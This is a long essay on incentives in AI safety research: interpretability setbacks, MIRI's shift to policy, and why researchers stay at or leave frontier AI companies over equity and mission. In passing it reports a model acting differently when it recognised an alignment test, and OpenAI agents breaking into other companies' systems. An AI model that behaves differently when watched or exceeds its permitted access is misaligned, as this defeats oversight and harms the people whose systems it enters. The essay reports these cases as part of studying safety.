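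Circumstances had also changed. In 2025, models began to behave differently when they recognised a test, which gave researchers a real problem to work on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 per cent of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent when Anthropic's researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. They subtracted a pattern derived from a single pair of prompts from the model's activations, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this simple method.

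The team had relatively little to lose by switching, compared with, for example, a doctoral student halfway through a thesis on SAEs. It had spent a year making slower progress than it could have, but its members kept their jobs, their access to frontier models and most of their skills. The moderators of LessWrong, the forum where the March results appeared, promoted the post partly because it reported a failure. The team also kept SAEs as one tool among several, and released a new collection of them for other researchers the same month it announced its pragmatic programme.

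### Groups that continued

Other researchers saw the same results and kept working on interpretability. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that understanding what models are thinking was of overriding importance, and set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He pointed out that for decades people had assumed it was impossible to see inside neural networks. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* argues that interpretability will let developers steer how a model learns during training. Goodfire's business is built on interpretability, so it also has a commercial reason to continue.

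The most detailed scientific case came from Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argued that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning, and that future AI will probably differ a lot from today's models, so researchers need knowledge that carries over. He also thought progress was measurable. A well-known 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than 1,500 channels across over two dozen of a model's components. His team could now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the team had trained new models designed to be easier to read.

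Some researchers had less reason to change course because they had expected less from SAEs. Sam Marks of Anthropic wrote in response to Smith and colleagues that he had always treated SAEs as a way to sort activations into rough clusters. He accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model "probably do have a big update to make". Two researchers with different expectations may therefore react differently to the same failure and both be reasoning well.

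By 2026 the evidence against the original hope for SAEs was stronger, but they had proved more useful than their harshest critics expected. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data where the true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well and still give a misleading account of what they contain. In the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues explain the mixed record by arguing that SAEs may be a poor way to act on concepts researchers can already name, but a good way to find concepts nobody thought to look for. DeepMind's team had reached much the same view.

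### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI's change was larger. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation in 2000, and for years it worked on *agent foundations*, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should think and act. This included problems such as how a system should judge mathematical claims it has not had time to check. Nate Soares, who led MIRI for several years, described the approach in 2015 as looking for what people would still be unable to solve if building safe AI were much simpler.

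Outsiders had long doubted MIRI's work. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that donations to the organisation were unlikely to reduce the danger from AI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had technical advisers review MIRI's research and, despite strong reservations about it, gave MIRI $500,000. A year later it gave $3.75 million, partly because an outside expert had praised a new MIRI result. Many of the experts McLean interviewed in 2023 and early 2024 criticised MIRI, and a common complaint about AI safety as a whole was that it relied too much on theory. Evan Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI, replied that researchers had lacked capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so the interviews do not include its own defence.

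MIRI gave different reasons for changing. Around 2017 it started a second, more practical line of research, which it kept mostly secret for fear of speeding up AI. In December 2020 it announced that this work had largely failed, meaning that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that alignment research in general was very unlikely to succeed in time. He also saw an opportunity for policy and public communication, because the public and politicians had begun to take the danger seriously after ChatGPT and GPT-4. MIRI would now put that work ahead of research, and seek an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

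MIRI thus left the path its critics had attacked without accepting most of their argument. Many of them had wanted it to do more experiments with real machine learning systems, but MIRI concluded that these would not save anyone either. The critics who said AI safety had neglected policy came closer to predicting what MIRI did, but McLean's interviewees were saying this at about the time MIRI was already changing. MIRI gave up hope in its research because of its own failure and turned to policy because the public mood had changed, neither of which shows that the mathematics was worthless.

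Secrecy makes it harder to judge what role criticism could have played. One of McLean's interviewees, Ajeya Cotra, thought MIRI had been too secretive about its results. Outsiders can't point out flaws in research they haven't seen. But a group that believes its discoveries could be dangerous has a reason to hide them, and MIRI lost publications and recognition by doing so.

The change was much harder on some of the people involved than on others. Yudkowsky had warned about AI for two decades, so campaigning for a halt suited his reputation. MIRI could afford the change because an anonymous supporter had given it about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. Its agent foundations researchers still believed in their work and left in 2024 to continue it independently, so MIRI changed course partly by losing members rather than persuading them.

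### Do incentives favour tractable work?

In December 2024, the theoretical researcher John Wentworth published "The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What to Do About It". He compared the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argued that most researchers worked on problems where they could make progress rather than the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

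Wentworth suggested two ways the field could tilt towards easier problems. Some people flinch away from a hard problem and find reasons to think an easier one matters more. Others try the hard problem, get nowhere and leave, while those who chose easier problems publish papers, win grants and train the next group of researchers. The second process would tilt the field even if every researcher were honest. He proposed recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of physics postdocs and building a partly separate community around the hard problems.

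An account from the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague fits this argument. In a comment on a later essay, one of its researchers recalled that in early 2023 the group had discussed several ideas for making language models more capable, including letting them write out their reasoning. The group chose not to publish these ideas and worked on theory instead. It had trouble keeping staff and raising money until about 2025, and the researcher thought it would have become richer and better known if it had pursued the other ideas. The group has grown since 2026, so funders did not ignore theory permanently. This account comes from only one group and relies partly on a guess about what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

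Gao described a similar problem within ambitious interpretability. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones. Progress would mean adopting stricter tests over time, but few people want to write a paper whose results look no more impressive than the last one's. In DeepMind's year of SAE research, too, researchers could keep reducing the reconstruction error and publishing the improvements without learning whether SAEs would help anyone catch a dangerous model.

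A related criticism is that people who enjoy machine learning tend to conclude that AI safety needs more machine learning. That is plausible, but the same criticism could apply to MIRI's mathematicians, who concluded that it needed more mathematics. Glitchwire's *Rethinking Mechanistic Interpretability in AI* reports Hendrycks's suggestion that interpretability appeals to "neats", researchers who prefer clean theories to messy experiments. DeepMind's team partly agreed, admitting that it shared the field's bias towards fancy methods. But it concluded that researchers' tastes made curiosity-driven basic science too popular, whereas Wentworth thought the field's incentives made tractable work too popular. If taste can explain a preference for either kind of research, it can't show which the field has too much of.

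Researchers can also be right to choose work they are good at. Someone who gets ten times as much done in machine learning as in mathematics should stay with machine learning unless the mathematical problem is more than ten times as valuable. But they would be wrong to conclude from their own skills that the whole field needs the same work.

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, made a broader argument in *What just happened?* (2026). He thinks AI safety researchers came to justify projects by their expected effect on the future, and that such reasoning is too flexible to keep anyone honest. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Several safety researchers developed it as a first step towards supervising AI more capable than its supervisors. It helped make ChatGPT a success,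 and in Ngo's view the next step never really came. He also describes how people defended speeding up one part of AI development by arguing that another part would still limit overall progress. Safety researchers found reasons to speed up each part in turn, so fewer such limits remained.

Ngo includes himself in the criticism. When he reread an old post criticising the AI companies, he found that he had strongly downvoted it, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. The Prague researcher added that people rarely decide to do harm for money or status; their beliefs shift until the rewarding choice seems helpful, and being intelligent only helps them argue for it better. That resembles what happened to the students assigned sides in a lawsuit, but neither Ngo nor the researcher measured how often it happens in AI safety. A history of projects that helped AI companies can't show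 what would have happened without those projects, or whether the people involved had reasoned badly at the time.

### The case for work with feedback

DeepMind's team answered the streetlight objection by arguing that, without a way to check their progress, researchers can spend months on an idea that leads nowhere and never find out. Its members therefore aim to decide within about two weeks whether a new direction shows promise. They conceded that undirected research might produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and disagreed among themselves about how much of it to do. Ngo objected in a comment that nobody could have said in advance what Newton's or Darwin's discoveries would be good for. But most people who pursue an idea without feedback won't make discoveries like those, and they can't tell this while they are doing the work.

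MIRI's history supports both sides. It worked for years on problems it considered fundamental, with donors who were willing to wait, and then lost hope. Wentworth could reply that a small group's failure is to be expected on a hard problem and doesn't make an easier problem more important. But researchers who treat lack of progress as normal need some other way to find out that their approach is wrong.

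The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how to supervise capable AI, gave Ngo a similar answer. The researcher argued that practical applications help separate real insights from illusory ones, and that people who skip simple methods can't tell whether a complicated one adds anything. In the researcher's view, judging progress by argument alone leaves a field open to intellectual fads. The researcher also thought that many early arguments for working on human feedback still looked sound, and that today's AI systems might have been more dangerous without that work.

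The researcher replied that they recognised the approach Ngo was attacking as their own and agreed that they should abandon it if it had made things worse, but asked for a more careful analysis of whether it had. Ngo answered that nobody could reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, and that he cared more about how far people had been rationalising. If Ngo is right, the researcher's condition for changing career cannot be reliably tested.

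## What keeps researchers at frontier AI companies when they think the work is dangerous?

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, turned to AI safety in 2023 without waiting for proof that his earlier work had done harm. On 8 October 2026 he published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that for a long time he had played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might be harmful. He called this "the trap of motivated reasoning". He said he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, but he could no longer believe it after ChatGPT came out.

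In August 2023, Bengio described the same change in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* and gave evidence a larger role. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument intellectually but still felt good about his research. Like many colleagues, he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. He first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its failures. Over the following winter and spring he grew more impressed, cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence, and conceded the critique about four years after he had first understood it.

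The two accounts are compatible but suggest different lessons. If Bengio ignored the danger because of a forecast that many experts shared, he made an ordinary mistake and corrected it when new evidence arrived. If he held on to the forecast because it let him keep working, his career was shaping his beliefs. His memory is weak evidence of which happened, and admitting self-deception suits a letter that urges others to examine their motives. But he didn't invent the admission for the letter, because the 2023 essay already described him as "somehow looking the other way".

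Bengio's story is mainly evidence about identity, because he was a professor rather than an employee of a frontier company. In a January interview (Fortune, 2026), he applied the same explanation to company staff, who in his view come to see their organisations as inherently beneficial and shut out thoughts that threaten that self-image. This is an outsider's account of other people's thinking, although he had spoken with leaders at the major companies.

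The letter is also a recruitment appeal. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, with an initial $30 million from donors that included Open Philanthropy, according to Fortune (2025). By October 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million, and Bengio wrote that LawZero and groups like it lacked time and "people like you". LawZero's need for staff gives him an interest in persuading researchers to leave their companies. It also makes leaving easier, because those who agree with him have another place to work.

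### Two departures in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He resigned in September 2026 and left the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself.

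Coxon left Anthropic after four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that employees' shares begin to vest, or become their own, after six months. By leaving before then, he gave up any gain from Anthropic's success. He still held shares in OpenAI, which may have made it easier for him to go without a salary. His warning was aimed at OpenAI as well, so it is hard to read it as an attempt to raise the value of those shares.

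Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argued that politicians were unlikely to restrain AI companies while nobody outside could see what the companies were doing. Benton did not mention shares. Benton could still use most of the same skills at METR, whereas Coxon gave up using his.

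Researchers can therefore leave a company without leaving their research path. Jan Leike, who helped lead safety research at OpenAI, left in May 2024 and soon joined Anthropic. The seven people who founded Anthropic in 2021 had left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. By 2026, Anthropic was one of OpenAI's strongest rivals. By acting on their criticism of OpenAI, the founders may have intensified the race that worries Coxon and Benton.

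### From contracts to shares

Until 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned. That May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI then said it would not take back vested shares. It dropped the promise from its standard exit paperwork and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

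Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements, which Carlsmith criticised when he joined the company in November 2025. By then Anthropic had stopped using them and no longer enforced the old ones. In September 2025 California passed a law to protect some frontier company staff who report catastrophic risks, but rules on confidential information remain.

Without those contracts, shares affect people in two ways. Unvested shares give them a reason to stay. If a researcher receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, leaving after one year would cost $3 million, and leaving after three would cost $1 million. New grants and a rising share price can keep the cost high for much longer. Vested shares give both current and former employees an interest in the company's success, which may make a researcher more reluctant to criticise the company, though not to leave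 it.

Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had usually worked there for years and presumably owned their shares by then. That would fit the idea that money delays departures, but someone with ten years at a company has also had more time to become disillusioned with it.

### Agreeing with the critics and staying

Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Coxon's who leads alignment science at Anthropic and once managed Benton, publicly agreed with Coxon that staff really believed AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He stayed at Anthropic, which he said was trying its best, though he acknowledged that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

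In an interview with TIME that Bengio quotes, Coxon described an atmosphere of "almost resignation" at work. He said people had accepted that the race was happening, so they kept working and tried to make their own part as safe as possible. Benton described many former colleagues as terrified by the systems they were building. Both were explaining why they had left and had reason to stress how worried their colleagues were, but many employees have said similar things under their own names.

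In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The programmer akrolsmir copied the list of signatories on 28 July, when it had 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Hubinger, Carlsmith and Coxon had signed. By 4 August the total had passed 1,300 (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026).

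Some of the 1,134 people who signed may not have thought their own work was dangerous. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous but that the option of slowing down was worth having. Others were more worried. Swante Scholz of Google feared that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that made a catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them.

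Signing also required little sacrifice compared with resigning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed, so his staff were hardly defying him by signing. Even so, 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have feared for their careers, and others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers.

Someone can accept that AI might kill everyone without accepting that their employer makes this more likely, or that they should leave. The people whose positions are best documented agree about the danger but differ about the company:

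| Researcher | View of the danger | View of the company | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% chance of human extinction within a decade | Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet | Stayed |
| Carlsmith | At least a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity's future | Anthropic probably does more good than harm | Joined |
| Benton | Humanity may not survive | Competition makes every frontier company neglect safety | Left for METR |
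| Coxon | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is acting responsibly | Left the industry |

Hubinger and Carlsmith may have accepted one part of the critique and rejected another, so staying or joining need not be a failure to act on a belief. Scholz's case is closer to a gap between belief and action, because Scholz accepts in the comment that the company is adding to the danger. But the table can't show whether people's views of their company came before their decisions or after them, and people who have decided to stay or leave have a reason to adopt a view that justifies the choice.

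### The case for staying

Carlsmith set out the arguments at length before starting at Anthropic. He thinks frontier companies can do useful things that outsiders can't, or can't do as well, such as studying the most capable models, publishing evidence of frightening behaviour, setting an example for the industry and telling governments credibly when the danger is growing. He also wanted to see how his own ideas about making AI safe would work in practice. He felt worse about the world when he imagined it without Anthropic, although he was less sure than he would have liked that the company did more good than harm.

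Carlsmith thought a person could do good inside an organisation that does harm overall, and he knew people at other companies who seemed to him to be doing so. Bengio conceded that staff have far more information and resources than the public, and called these real reasons to stay.

One argument for working at these companies is that a persuasive employee can change the beliefs that colleagues come to share. A reader made this argument in reply to Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, adding that an engineer who builds models might be even more persuasive than a safety researcher, since colleagues expect safety researchers to worry. Engineers might also learn of dangerous work sooner and be able to report it.

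It is hard to check how much influence insiders have had. OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Safety staff may have pushed for the pause, but a break-in on that scale could have alarmed leaders even at a company with no safety staff. Carlsmith was wary of any argument for joining Anthropic that relied on the company doing the right thing at great commercial cost.

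Leaving can also bring influence. Coxon's resignation post passed 115 million views within about a day. That is a much larger audience than he could have reached as an employee, but the next person to resign can't count on it. Fortune (2026) suggests that the timing helped, since Americans had turned against data centres earlier that year. There was no such public mood when Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024.

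### Would someone worse take the job?

Benton described safety researchers as feeling trapped. If they leave, less conscientious people take their place, and if they stay, they risk taking part in enormous harm. Suppose a researcher's work reduces the danger by *g* and increases it by *h*, perhaps by making the company faster or more trusted, while a replacement would reduce it by *g′* and increase it by *h′*. The benefit of staying is then

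(g − g′) − (h − h′)

If a researcher does 10 units of good and 12 of harm, and their replacement would do 7 of good and 12 of harm, staying is better by 3 units, even though the job does more harm than good. The researcher can also take credit for only 3 of the 10 units of good, because the replacement would have done the other 7. People who excuse the harm in their work on the grounds that a replacement would do it anyway rarely discount the good in the same way.

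The result depends on the replacement being worse at safety but just as good at everything else. A less able replacement might do only 8 units of harm, which would make staying 1 unit worse than leaving. Ellen similarly preferred that less talented and less reputable people staff the companies, and argued that safety research helps companies make sellable products and that visible safety teams help them recruit idealists and reassure politicians. If so, an excellent safety researcher may have a higher *h* than they realise.

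If nobody fills the post, though, leaving removes 10 units of good and 12 of harm, an improvement of 2. A company can probably replace one researcher, but it would struggle to replace a hundred who left together. Each of the hundred might correctly conclude that leaving alone would make things worse, even though leaving together could make them better. That is why Bengio and Coxon addressed their appeals to researchers as a group. Fortune (2026) quotes Coxon asking whether researchers should keep their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions.

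The companies reason about one another in much the same way. Carlsmith thought a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence with today's knowledge, and he saw only one viable justification for trying, which was that somebody else would do it anyway. He did not conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone, because some competitors seemed determined to continue whatever others did. Bengio rejected this reasoning, along with each company's belief that it would be the only one to use the technology morally. The disagreement is partly about facts, because the case for staying in the race would be much weaker if OpenAI and Google would slow down once Anthropic did.

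### Taking the shares

Carlsmith accepted that a job at Anthropic could distort his judgement. Colleagues might gradually change his views, and his shares in the company would give him a reason not to harm its prospects. He had published many of his opinions before joining, and he planned to keep talking to people who disagreed and to live in a way that would let him leave. He and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval to write about his work there but could write freely about everything else. If this arrangement stopped him from writing what he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

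A reader asked Carlsmith why he should own shares in Anthropic when he would be helping to shape its models. If he ever concluded that a model was unsafe to release, saying so could cost him a great deal of money. Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. He decided to take them for now, partly to give money away, but he also mentioned security, freedom, helping his family and perhaps raising children. This is unusually direct evidence that pay matters to someone who thinks the work is dangerous, although it doesn't show that pay was the deciding reason he joined Anthropic.

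When Carlsmith signed "Pacing the Frontier" eight months after starting at Anthropic, he linked to an essay he had published in March 2026 on restraining AI development. He therefore continued to support restraint publicly after the move, at least while Anthropic's chief executive was supporting the same statement.

Another Anthropic employee, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, thought shares had a tiny influence compared with friends and colleagues. He said he had never noticed his own shares influencing him when he argued for something that would cost the company money. A reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the employee agreed that outsiders had good reason to doubt him.

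Donating shares can even increase the conflict of interest, because Anthropic matches the gifts. Relatively early employees can donate up to half their shares, and the company adds three times as much. Someone with $10 million in shares could donate $5 million and have Anthropic add $15 million. If the shares then lost half their value, the employee would lose $2.5 million and the charities would lose $10 million. An employee who cares mainly about those charities would have more reason to want Anthropic to succeed after donating.

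Anthropic's IPO has made these sums more concrete. It raised a record $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Nolan reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, on 19 November, and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month. Shares worth $10 million at the first close would be worth less than $6 million at a valuation of $1 trillion.

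The flotation could give some employees less financial reason to stay and others more. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) described many people at OpenAI and Anthropic as soon-to-be billionaires or owners of tens of millions of dollars. Once they can sell their shares, they won't need a salary. A recent recruit whose shares haven't vested has much more to lose by leaving. Departures over the next few years may show whether money was keeping people at these companies, but only if those studying the departures can distinguish people who leave out of concern from people who leave because they can afford to retire.

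### Mission and colleagues

For some of the people who stay, there is better evidence that belief in the mission keeps them there than that pay does. Hubinger had worked on these dangers for almost a decade, according to Benton, starting long before anyone got rich from language models. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism.

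That history shows why they joined, but believing in a sincere mission can still stop people from noticing when a company has drifted from it. Anthropic says it wants to create a "race to the top", in which it proves that a careful company can succeed and competitors copy its standards. An employee who believes this can see each commercial success as progress on safety. Benton, who had worked at Anthropic, concluded that competition pushed every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected the pressure to make companies do so. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing ahead.

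Some former allies no longer believe in the mission. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". More than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the flotation. Amodei said that day that an obsession with safety had been part of the company from the start, but three former employees and two other sources told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

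Loyalty to colleagues has the least evidence. The employee who discussed his shares said that social pressures also affected his judgement, including having a stable, high-status job, not wanting to hurt people's feelings and enjoying knowing things that outsiders don't. He thought that even choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco affected people's views on AI at least ten times as much as shares did, but this is one person's guess about himself and his friends. Close ties also don't always stop people from leaving. Benton praised Hubinger's sincerity but still left his company, and Bengio appealed to former students' respect for him as a reason to leave.

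### Who is left inside

Selection effects can come from hiring as well as from resignations. Suppose a company starts with 300 employees, 80 per cent of whom mainly want to prevent a catastrophe. It then hires 4,700 more, only 20 per cent of whom have that as their main goal. The overall share falls to about 24 per cent. Anthropic has grown to more than 5,000 people, so new hires could explain much of the cultural change that Nolan's sources describe.

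Resignations could reduce the share of worried researchers further, but the best-known departures of 2026 were too few to have much direct effect. Coxon and Benton were two worried people in a company of thousands. Their departures matter more if they discourage other worried researchers from applying. Those researchers might go to METR or LawZero instead, and Anthropic would hire more people who had never worried. Anyone who stayed to influence their colleagues would then find fewer of them willing to listen.

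## Does having a stake in a conclusion show that it is wrong?

Carlsmith took shares in Anthropic, but that doesn't make him wrong to think the company probably does more good than harm. A mechanic who says a car needs new brakes will earn money by fitting them, but the brakes may still be worn. Philosophers use the term *genetic fallacy* for the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he had thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake that seized its own tail, and the evidence supported the ring even though dreams are a poor guide to chemistry.

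Who makes a claim still matters to people who can't check it. A driver who can see the brake pads doesn't need to trust the mechanic, but few outsiders can judge a dispute about sparse autoencoders for themselves. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) points out that much of what people believe they know comes from other people's testimony. Outsiders have to decide how much to trust an expert, and that depends partly on the expert's stake in the conclusion.

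### What an interested expert's word is worth

An outsider who thinks a critique is equally likely to be sound or false might ask an expert about it. The table compares a disinterested expert with one whose career depends on the criticised research path. The figures are illustrative because nobody has measured how often experts reject sound critiques.

| Expert | False critiques rejected | Sound critiques rejected | Chance the critique is false after a rejection | Chance it is sound after a concession |
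|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 82% | 89% |
| Interested | 98 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 58% | 94% |

The disinterested expert rejects 110 critiques, of which 90 are false, so a rejection raises the chance that the critique is false from 50 to 82 per cent. The interested expert rejects 168, of which 98 are false, so a rejection raises that chance only to 58 per cent. But the interested expert is right in 30 of 32 concessions (94 per cent), compared with 80 of 90 (89 per cent) for the disinterested expert.

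An interested expert's rejection of a critique is still some evidence, though weak, that the critique is false. It would be evidence for the critique only if the expert rejected sound critiques more often than false ones, and a stake alone gives little reason to expect that. A concession from such an expert is valuable but rare. In this example the expert concedes only 30 of 100 sound critiques, so an outsider who waits for a concession will miss most of them.

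It also matters whether experts reached their views separately. If five interested experts each examined a critique independently and rejected it, the chance that the critique is false would rise to 84 per cent, but it would stay at 58 per cent if four of them had trusted the fifth.

### Critics have stakes too

Critics also have careers, funders and identities. Outsiders learn little when someone known for attacking a research path calls it worthless, but they learn a lot when the same critic admits that it has produced something useful. Bengio spoke against his own interest in 2023 when he conceded that his life's work might be dangerous. By October 2026 he was recruiting for LawZero, which exists because of that danger, so he then had an interest in warning about it. That made his testimony somewhat weaker evidence, but it did not make his arguments worse.

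People can also discount one another too much. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) models scientists who treat evidence as less certain when it comes from people whose beliefs differ from their own. In the model, the community can split into two camps that stop learning from each other, even though everyone is gathering real evidence. A stake is a better reason than disagreement to discount someone's word, but people may look for stakes only among those who disagree with them.

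Johnston examined a dispute of this kind on Twitter after Coxon's resignation. He collected more than 10,000 tweets and identified dozens of accounts that attacked people who warned about AI. He traced much of the activity to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House, and concluded that the charge of a paid campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". But he also found frequent attacks from commentators with no known ties to the industry. Johnston also has a stake, because he founded a watchdog group that campaigns for closer oversight of AI companies.

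### Are AI companies' warnings self-serving?

In September 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in AI development, while Anthropic and OpenAI were considering selling shares to the public. Critics suspected the companies wanted to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to persuade governments to restrict AI to a few large firms. An article in Fortune (2024) had already argued that talk of imminent doom "makes the AI sound smarter than it really is" and drives up share prices.

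Outsiders should take a company's warning seriously if giving it hurts the company, because it then resembles a concession by an interested expert. A warning that helps the company is worth much less as testimony. AI shares fell in the days after the executives spoke, as Lennard (2026) acknowledges in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. But Anthropic raised a record sum from investors two months later, so the warnings can't have frightened them much. Coxon's case is clearer, because he gave up unvested shares when he left.

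Alexander rejected all the suspected motives. He argued that such a plot would be foolish, that the leaders had held these views before they had companies, and that independent experts were just as worried. He cited a 62-page discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei, who did not then work in technology, debated the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. According to openparliament.ca, David Krueger similarly told Canadian politicians that the story of a publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

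Alexander relied on Katja Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers for the views of independent experts. A majority saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a lasting loss of control, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. He also named Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning who became a prominent campaigner. He called both unaffiliated, although Hinton had worked at Google until 2023. Yann LeCun, the third pioneer he named, says he isn't worried, but he also has a stake because he runs an AI company.

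The survey results depend heavily on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a different survey, in which only 3 per cent of researchers named a threat to human existence as their greatest worry. More named malicious use (11 per cent) or misinformation (9 per cent). These results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about fraud this year.

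Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who regretted taking part in one of the surveys by Grace's group, objected that it asked about extinction without saying how AI would cause it. Grace replied that it was important to know whether most researchers considered the risk a concern, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. People may give 10 per cent as a safe answer to a vague question. The surveys are therefore better evidence that concern extends well beyond the companies than of how large the danger is. A newer survey also suggests widespread concern, since more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

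The best answer to Alexander is *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026), which appeared five weeks before his post. It accepts that company insiders believe their own warnings, but argues that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement that grew up around online debates about how to think clearly, and that its members have talked themselves into the same conclusions. If so, a hundred worried employees may provide little more evidence than one, as with the four experts who trusted the fifth. Alexander's own evidence from 2013 supports this argument, because Amodei was already debating with Yudkowsky, who founded the community's main forum.

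Karpf's argument weakens the testimony of company staff more than it weakens the survey, because most of the 1,580 researchers surveyed were academics and few are likely to be Rationalists. It also doesn't show that the warnings are false. Karpf comes close to dismissing a close-knit group's arguments because the group resembles a cult, which would be another case of the genetic fallacy, since such a group can still be right.

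Other critics judged the companies by their conduct. Baker (2026), in *The Big Whine*, compared them to a fertiliser company that announces its product causes cancer and keeps making it. He argued that if their leaders were sincere, they would shut the companies down. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. This conduct is a fair reason to doubt the leaders' sincerity, but it is also consistent with a sincere belief that competitors would carry on regardless.

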